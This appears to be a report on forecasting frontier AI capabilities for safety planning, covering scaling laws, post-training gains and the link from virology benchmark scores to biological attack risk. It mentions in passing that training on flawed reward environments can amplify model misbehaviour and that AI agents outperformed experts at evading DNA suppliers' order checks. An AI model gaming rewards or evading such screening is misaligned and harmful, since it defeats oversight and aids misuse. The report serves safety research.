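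This limits the 2023 argument. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also tried the Brier score, a smooth metric that penalises a model more the further its probabilities are from the right answer. It didn't restore the lost predictability, because it still depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. They suggest forecasting those probabilities as well, but they measured correlations and didn't test a forecast of a larger model.

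### From compute to loss to score

The most common forecasting method has two stages. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it: the forecaster first fits loss to compute and then fits the benchmark score to loss. The second curve is often an S-shape,

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the loss. For a multiple-choice test, $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a$ is how far the score can rise above it, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $k$ sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The loss can come from general text or from the benchmark's own correct answers. Meta used the second kind for its Llama 3 models. Either way, the forecaster has to fit new constants for each benchmark and family of models.

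The method works only if scores follow loss along a regular curve, and often they don't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or were too noisy to use.

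Details of the experiment could also change the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, whose developers had used a different number of answer choices in the test.

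The 39% doesn't measure the share of all abilities that are predictable. Some tasks look irregular only because the models tested are too similar in loss. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but did show one among models with a wider range of losses. The paper also sorted existing results by the shape of their curves rather than forecasting a new model's scores. Still, a safety engineer has to forecast whichever abilities are dangerous and can't choose only predictable benchmarks, as a developer making a marketing chart can.

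The relationship between loss and benchmark scores depends most on the training data. In their later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes, architectures or tokenizers differ, provided that they were trained on the same data. Changing the data breaks this relationship. For example, a filter that removes weapons-related biology could greatly lower a model's score on tests of hazardous knowledge while hardly affecting its loss on general text. A developer that fitted its curve before adding the filter would overestimate the danger. If it instead added more biology papers after fitting the curve, it would underestimate the danger.

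### Fitting scores directly to compute

A forecaster can also skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with the formula

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the score, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, to take a made-up value, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 65%, and a hundred times raises it to about 76%.

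Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. In the paper's comparison of methods, the direct formula's predictions were off by an average of 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted score and compounding.

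The headline figure makes the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they were. The errors the paper lists for all twelve benchmarks average 4.7%, and the largest were 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test. Those two measure abilities closer to the ones that worry safety engineers than the multiple-choice tests do. The errors are still small in absolute terms, averaging two percentage points.

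For a new hazard, the bigger problem is that the team left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy to fit. The paper warns that extrapolation becomes reliable only after models pass a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. If no small model can yet do a dangerous task, there are no usable scores to fit the formula to.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar formula on tasks that require the model to write out a solution. They used GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded. This measure is better suited to assessing misuse than a single-attempt score, because $k$ can represent the number of times an attacker tries.

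The researchers used models from a public family called Pythia, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the benchmark scores of the model trained with the most compute, about 2.2 × 10²² operations, using models trained with progressively less. On GSM8K, forecasts for one attempt or a hundred were reliable if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Forecasts for ten thousand attempts required about a thirtieth. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

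"Reliable" here means an error of about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 5%, the forecast would fall between roughly 3.7% and 6.7%. An engineer could use that range to choose safeguards if they changed at a pass rate of 20%, but not if they changed at 5%.

The researchers also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants of this formula were stable even when it was fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Its predictions were no more accurate overall, but a forecaster who only has very small models would have more reason to trust them.

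### Learning to extrapolate

A forecaster can train a neural network on the histories of past training runs instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, did this with 144 runs of models between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks during training. Their network takes the scores from the first part of a new run and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts how the scores will develop.

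The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points on runs it hadn't seen, including models of up to 12 billion parameters. S-shaped curves fitted to loss were off by 3.56 points. That comparison favours the curves, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The 3.56 points therefore include only the error in predicting scores from loss. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, the curves were off by 3.57 points, barely better than the 3.87 points from always guessing the average score of the training runs.

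The network also gave a range with each prediction. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. A safety requirement written for the top of a forecast range needs ranges like these, which Apple's direct formula doesn't provide.

The network can't forecast a run that hasn't started, because it needs the scores from the first fifth of the run to predict the rest. On a hundred-day run, the developer would get the forecast on day 20, after choosing the data and settling the building's security. That would still leave 80 days to strengthen test environments or prepare limits on internal use. The study also covers only classification tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for writing programs or carrying out long projects.

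### When every small model scores zero

All of these methods struggle to predict an ability that first appears at the frontier. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) proposes a way to do this. Fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting alone did, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in even weaker ones. The researchers measured this shift and extrapolated back to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate when a model that had not been fine-tuned on the task would acquire the ability.

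According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, this method can predict whether an ability will appear in models with up to four times more compute. That range is short, roughly one step up for a developer that scales quickly. But the method can forecast an ability that existing models don't show, which the other formulas can't do.

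Another approach measures how well a model predicts each step of an expert's written solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that a model may recognise the crucial steps before it can produce them. They combined 80 such measures, including how often the model's top prediction matched the expert's next token. Across 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the combined measure's rankings on difficult tests had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

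Patel and colleagues also used such measures to predict scores later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. To apply this to a weapons task, a developer would need an expert's worked solution, which would be dangerous to write down and store. The developer could instead use solutions to harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the forecast would be somewhat less accurate.

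### Forecasting the highest reachable score

Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can score very differently, depending on the data and on what the developer does after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute would not exceed, rather than the average score. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 they tested themselves.

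To find it, they fitted an S-shaped curve that treats errors in the two directions unequally. If $u$ is the true score minus the predicted ceiling, the penalty is essentially

$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} 0.98\,u & \text{if } u \geq 0 \\ 0.02\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

so a model one point above the curve counts 49 times as much as a model one point below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceilings came out at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

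A ceiling suits safety requirements better than an average because a safeguard has to hold for the strongest model the developer might end up with. The average includes many models that were post-trained badly or for some other purpose, and it is a poor guide to how capable a skilled thief could make a stolen model. The unequal penalty treats forecasting too little ability as worse than forecasting too much, as a safety planner would, but the ratio of 49 comes from the choice of 98%, not from the actual consequences of the two errors.

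The ceiling almost always rose with compute, while the scores of models straight out of pretraining sometimes fell. The researchers fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

Maths was the main exception. In a separate fit based on model size, the estimated ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations, and the fit based on compute gives a ceiling of 54% for that amount. A developer that had based its requirements on the 54% ceiling would have been badly unprepared. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true ceiling may be higher than their estimate if a better recipe is missing from the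 data. One model in fifty would exceed even a correct 98th-percentile ceiling, so a requirement for a severe hazard would need an added margin.

### The distance to a frontier run

A large frontier training run uses roughly 10²⁶ operations, forty times what Google used for PaLM in 2022. The published studies cover only much smaller runs.

| Study | Largest models | How far ahead it predicted | Shortfall from 10²⁶ operations |
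|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues | 13 billion parameters; up to about 10²³ operations | No forecast, only correlations | 1,000-fold |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 1 billion parameters in the models they tested themselves | No forecast, only the shape of trends | More than 10,000-fold |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion parameters; about 4 × 10²² operations | 6.7 times the compute | 2,500-fold |
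| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | 12 billion parameters; 2.2 × 10²² operations | About 100 times the compute | 4,600-fold |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion parameters | 5 times the compute, within one run | About 4,600-fold for the 12-billion model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ceilings quoted at 10²⁴ operations | Three months, at compute levels already in the data | 100-fold |

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the frontier because they also fitted a GPQA ceiling to closed frontier models whose compute is known. The same S-shaped curve described that ceiling well. They deliberately avoided predicting beyond the range of compute in their data, but a developer planning its largest run has to make such predictions.

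Frontier developers may have better forecasts than these. They can train small models on the same data as the large one, which removes one of the main causes of failure, and they can do much larger trial runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 coding forecast extrapolated across at least a thousandfold increase in compute, further than any study in the table, but only for a selected set of problems.

The compute needed for a forecast depends on which of the published extrapolation distances holds at larger scale. If a hundredfold extrapolation works, a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations needs a trial model of 10²⁴, which adds 1% to the compute. If only a 6.7-fold extrapolation works, the trial model needs 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15% of the full run. That is six times the compute used to train PaLM, and a model trained with that much compute using today's methods could be dangerous enough to need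 its own safeguards before training starts.

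## Capability added after pretraining

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would describe only the raw pretrained model, which developers rarely release. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Capabilities gained from later training, longer reasoning, tools and surrounding software need a separate forecast.

Training and software added after pretraining can make a model better at, for example, finding a security flaw in a large program. Pretraining exposes the model to text about most kinds of flaw. Reinforcement learning then gives it practice at finding them. It also learns to reason at length before answering, so it can trace a possible flaw through several files, drop it and try another. With tools, it can run the program and see whether it crashes. Agent software, often called a harness, saves the model's notes and feeds results back to it,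 so it can work for hours. A team of agents can split up the files and check one another's findings. Raschka says that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

Some of these methods may not exist when pretraining starts. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. Anyone analysing GPT-4o's hazards before its pretraining would have had to anticipate GPT-5's capabilities before any company had released a reasoning model.

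The stages after pretraining improve some abilities more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the ceiling that post-trained models reach at the same compute. The pretrained models were close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on hard maths problems and on following instructions. A forecast of what a model will know about viruses may therefore stay fairly accurate after post-training, while a forecast of whether it can carry out a long project probably won't.

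### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's December 2026 figures show how much a forecast based on loss alone can miss. They compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The losses and scores below come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Score predicted from loss | Error |
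|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Used to draw the line | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Used to draw the line | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 127 | 15.5 too low |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 128 | 21 too low |

The predictions come from a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model:

$$\text{predicted score} = 127 + 10 \times \frac{0.904 - L}{0.904 - 0.876}$$

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an error of 21 points would have put the forecast for o3 about a year and a half behind. The forecast would also have ranked GPT-4.5, which came third, as the most capable of the four models. Reaching o3's score on this line through pretraining alone would have required the loss to fall to about 0.84, a drop more than twice as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

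A line through two points is a crude forecast, and a better one would have had a different slope. But no slope could have predicted the gap between GPT-4o and o1, because their losses are the same. Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, that loss isn't comparable with OpenAI's.)

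Loss has been a much better guide to the capabilities of Anthropic's models in 2026. 机器之心 gives the loss and score for seven of them, from Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to an unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.225. A straight line fitted to the other six predicts a score of about 185 for the November model, which scored 186.3. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's post-training changed less between these models than OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o1. This is an easy test, though, because it uses the November model's measured loss. Everything at the company was also improving over those few months, so a line fitted to the scores by date might have predicted the result about as well.

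Capability forecasts based on loss seem to work while post-training stays much the same, and to fail when a developer adopts a new kind of post-training. A developer writing requirements before pretraining can't tell whether it will adopt a new kind in the next two years.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

It would help to know how much later stages usually add in a year. Ivanov estimated this in November 2026 from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The estimate comes from a linear regression, which finds the constants that best fit

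$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the pretrained model, adjusted for its tokenizer, and $t$ is the date on which the finished model came out. The constant $b$ is negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score. The constant $c$ is the gain per year between models with the same loss, and it came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

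Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Gains at a fixed loss were therefore 52% as fast as the overall trend (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the 19 models' scores.

The date stands in for everything that improved apart from the loss, including reinforcement learning, training examples and longer reasoning. The regression can't separate their effects. The effect of the date is also hard to separate from that of the loss, because newer models tend to have lower losses and the 19 models include few exceptions. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. Restricting the data to one developer's models could change the result noticeably, although 52% stayed within the error bars in every such check. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed models at the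 frontier.

For a safety engineer, the more serious limitation is that all 19 were reasoning models. The sample begins after the largest recent change in post-training, so the rate of 6.9 points a year measures gradual improvement in an existing method. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about eleven months, with almost no change in loss. At Ivanov's rate, the gain over that time would have been about 6 points, but it was 22.

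Someone other than the original developer may add the capability. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, ran more reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning for coding. The model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on one coding benchmark, and from 21.5% to 27.3% on a harder test of work in a computer terminal. These gains are modest, and Cognition was trying to make a useful product, but a criminal group with the same weights could train the model on other tasks.

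### Why the index shows no break in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR suggests this is because scores depend on how well a model uses long outputs as well as on its pretraining. Techkoll reports that the idea comes from a research note of 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich.

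One model may gain a great deal from writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning, while another starts repeating itself after 5,000. Both indices let a model write as much as is useful, so better use of long outputs raises the score even if the loss hardly changes. METR adds that the balance between loss and the use of long outputs has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

Some invented numbers show how this could hide a break. Suppose that in 2025 better use of long outputs added 12 points to OpenAI's score and better pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 they added 3 and 11. The index would have risen by 14 points in both years, even though the loss fell much faster in 2026.

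METR presents this only as a possible explanation. Its research notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. Scoring the same models with a fixed limit on output length would test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, a break should appear in early 2026 under a tight limit.

Some evidence suggests that a new post-training method can change a company's pace of progress at a time that can't be predicted from its models' loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the ECI down by company. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the later change may simply reflect large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic a year after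 it reached OpenAI. Another explanation is that AI systems doing research sped Anthropic up. The data are sparse and noisy, and both causes could have contributed.

If METR's hypothesis is correct, the index's trend has been steady since 2024 partly by luck, because progress in pretraining picked up as progress in using long outputs slowed. A forecaster who extends the index in a straight line assumes that a speedup in one will keep offsetting a slowdown in the other, but both could speed up in the same year.

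### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers would have less guessing to do if they could forecast the results of reinforcement learning as well as they forecast loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large attempt, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They describe the progress of a training run with an S-shaped curve:

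$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves before reinforcement learning, and $R_C$ is the share it solves after an amount of compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 chip-hours and $B = 1$ reaches 40% at 2,000 chip-hours, 52% at 8,000 and 56% at 18,000.

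The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted results over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

This is a real advance, but it falls well short of OpenAI's ten-thousandfold extrapolation from smaller models to GPT-4's loss. The curve extrapolates only two- or threefold, and it is fitted to the early part of the run it predicts, so the pretrained model must already exist. It applies to one model and one set of training data. The 1,000 maths problems used to measure performance were held back from the collection the model trained on, so this is closer to predicting performance on a familiar kind of problem than to predicting a new skill.

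Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling varies with the training recipe. In one case, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%. A forecast fitted before that change would have put the model's maximum at 52%. A better pretrained model also changes the curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

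Developers also disagree about the shape of the curve. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "sustained log-linear climbs", in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over a short range of compute, this pattern is indistinguishable from an S-curve. The model in the example above scores 33%, 40% and 47% at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 chip-hours, an equal gain for each doubling. At 64,000 chip-hours, the S-curve gives 59%, while continuing those equal gains gives 73%. If a safeguard became mandatory at 65%, the developer would need it under the log-linear forecast but not under the S-curve.

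Results in one subject don't carry over reliably to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. The team also found that how well curves fitted early in a run predicted its later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. So a good forecast for maths is weak evidence about how the same training will affect a model's laboratory skills.

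The longest extrapolation comes from video games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found scaling laws in two game environments that held for training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. But these were small programs learning to play from scratch, and according to the paper, reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

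The amount of compute is also hard to forecast. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, which is well beyond the range over which the researchers' own curves have held. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so reinforcement learning on that scale could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. A forecaster would have had to guess how much compute a developer would add.

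### Analysing the hazards again before post-training

A developer could repeat the hazard analysis once pretraining ends. By then it has measured the loss, can test the pretrained model directly, and knows most of what the first round of post-training will contain.

Giving the pretrained model many attempts at each dangerous task can help a developer estimate what post-training will add. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reliable at tasks it can already do occasionally, and Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this. After training, their models typically solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts than the original models. If this always happened, the pretrained model's success rate within 1,024 attempts would be an upper limit on what post-training could achieve, and the developer could write requirements for that level of capability.

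But it doesn't always happen. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, and training on maths raised the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This exception is awkward because a new hazardous capability will probably resemble BoxNet, with the original model succeeding a few times by luck or not at all.

The developer could also start the reinforcement learning, stop early and fit a curve to the results. Such curves have held for only two or three times the compute, so a cautious developer would test again each time the compute doubles. At this stage, the developer can still act on the analysis by leaving exploit-writing out of the training tasks, strengthening the test environment before giving the model tools, or limiting who uses the model internally. It can also look for badly designed rewards, which it could not have done before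 pretraining if the training environments had not been built yet. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, and that intensive training on a flawed one can amplify misbehaviour.

A second analysis comes too late to inform decisions about training data and the security of the weights. A thief who copies the pretrained weights can do the post-training elsewhere, so it doesn't help much that the developer hasn't started it.

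A security requirement therefore has to cover the most capable system that anyone could build on those weights while they are worth stealing. Before pretraining, the developer can take the forecast for the pretrained model and add the gradual gains of about 7 points a year that Ivanov measured. That is a minimum, because GPT-4o's history shows that one new method can add three times as much. Forecasts of agents need a similar allowance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each benchmark, one for a basic agent and one for an agent with improved software, tools and prompts. A safety requirement should be based on the higher forecast, because users will make such improvements too.

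A developer has more control over the later stages of its own work on a model than over what a thief does with stolen weights. Before pretraining, it can commit to repeating the hazard analysis before each round of post-training and before giving the model new tools or agent software. This requires no forecast. For a model like GPT-4o, it would have meant a series of analyses over at least 18 months. If the developer publishes the weights, it can analyse only the version it releases, because it does not control the training that others do afterwards.

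## From benchmark scores to hazards

How dangerous a model is depends partly on who uses it, what else they need to cause harm and how much its answers help them. Even a developer that could predict every benchmark score of its next model exactly, including the gains from post-training and better agent software, wouldn't know how dangerous the model would be.

Researchers have studied this most closely in biology. The worry there is that a model that does well on a virology test can help someone without training do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and that this person will then carry out an attack. There is less evidence for each step in this argument than for the one before it.

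### From a virology test to useful help

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) explains that developers once used such tests to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to replace one. Now that models outperform the experts, the tests can't rule out danger, but a high score doesn't establish it either.

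The next question is whether novices can use a model's capabilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer-based tasks and no laboratory work. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which means the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer.

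*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

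Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is much less help than the test scores suggested, but the trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also used the models unevenly, and two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

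Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the feel for a procedure that people get from doing it, is only part of the explanation. They used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine one decision in the DNA task, choosing which pieces to join. This is a computer problem that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) suggested by the original count.

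Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who did choose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

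### Turning a score into an amount of help

With a curve relating test scores to the amount of help a model gives novices, a forecaster could turn a predicted score for the next model into a predicted effect. To draw one, researchers would have to run the same trial on several models with different scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists one that gives two points on such a curve. People did 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, and 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4. Most of the other trials it lists found no significant effect, and they differ too much in tasks and participants to be put on the same curve.

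Laboratory trials are also slow. METR notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out while the 153-person trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, but METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests in between. These trials would eventually supply the data points for a curve, though each point would come from models that developers had already replaced.

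Quicker trials fit the release schedule but measure less. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Reflection's model Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection checked the plans against a list of 14 things that a working protocol should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the study isn't statistically significant.

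The comparison with Kimi K3 also uses a different baseline from the earlier trials. It measures how much Beam adds to what people can already get from another model, rather than to what they can find on the internet. That is reasonable for a release decision, but the baseline rises with every new model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, uses "risk creep" for the danger that each model adds only a little risk beyond the last while the total keeps growing.

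### From help to an attack

No experiment covers the last step, from performing individual tasks to carrying out an attack. The participants in Hong and colleagues' study didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks instead of completing a whole project. An attacker would have to do all of that and release the result without getting caught.

A simple model shows what this does to a forecast. Let $N$ be the number of people a year who seriously try, $a$ the chance that one of them gets the materials, $m$ the chance of then making the virus and $r$ the chance of releasing it effectively. The expected number of attacks a year is

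$$N \times a \times m \times r$$

With the invented values $N = 20$, $a = 0.2$, $m = 0.01$ and $r = 0.3$, the expected rate is 0.012 attacks a year, or about one every 83 years. If a model multiplies $m$ by between 0.74 and 2.62, the range from the laboratory trial, the rate lies between 0.009 and 0.031, a 3.5-fold spread. But if $N$ is known only to lie between 2 and 200, that alone gives a hundredfold spread. A perfect forecast of the virology score would slightly reduce the spread due to $m$ but not the spread due to $N$.

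The factors aren't independent of the model either. A model that makes the project look feasible may lead more people to try. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. So $a$ could rise along with $m$. The review also describes work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from purchased DNA. But a novice with accurate guidance may still fail to complete the work, as the 153-person trial showed for earlier models.

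Biologists disagree about how much novices' inexperience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the participants without AI kept human cells alive through the required stages, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

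The reactor's engineers could estimate from experience how often cooling systems fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers developers do give often come from experts rather than historical data. A developer that forecasts a virology score to within two points will still have to rely on judgment for most of the chain from score to hazard.

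### Precursory capabilities

One way to shorten the chain from benchmark scores to hazards is to forecast the component skills that a hazard requires. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking these skills, which it describes as "but for" skills because the harmful action would be impossible without them. Developers would place each skill on a scale from basic abilities to nearly catastrophic ones. They would tell government AI institutes as soon as they found one of these skills in a model, before releasing it.

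Apollo Research presents these skills as early warnings and doesn't say that they are easier to forecast, but there is reason to think they often are. Small models may already have some of them, so forecasters can fit a curve to scores above zero. The skills also involve fewer steps, so errors in forecasting each step compound less. Testers can often measure them safely, too. Choosing DNA pieces for a harmless virus is a good example because it is essential to the task, is done on a computer and has an answer that anyone can check.

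If a hazard really does require all of the skills $A_1$ to $A_k$, their forecasts put a ceiling on its probability:

$$P(\text{hazard}) \leq \min\big(P(A_1), \dots, P(A_k)\big)$$

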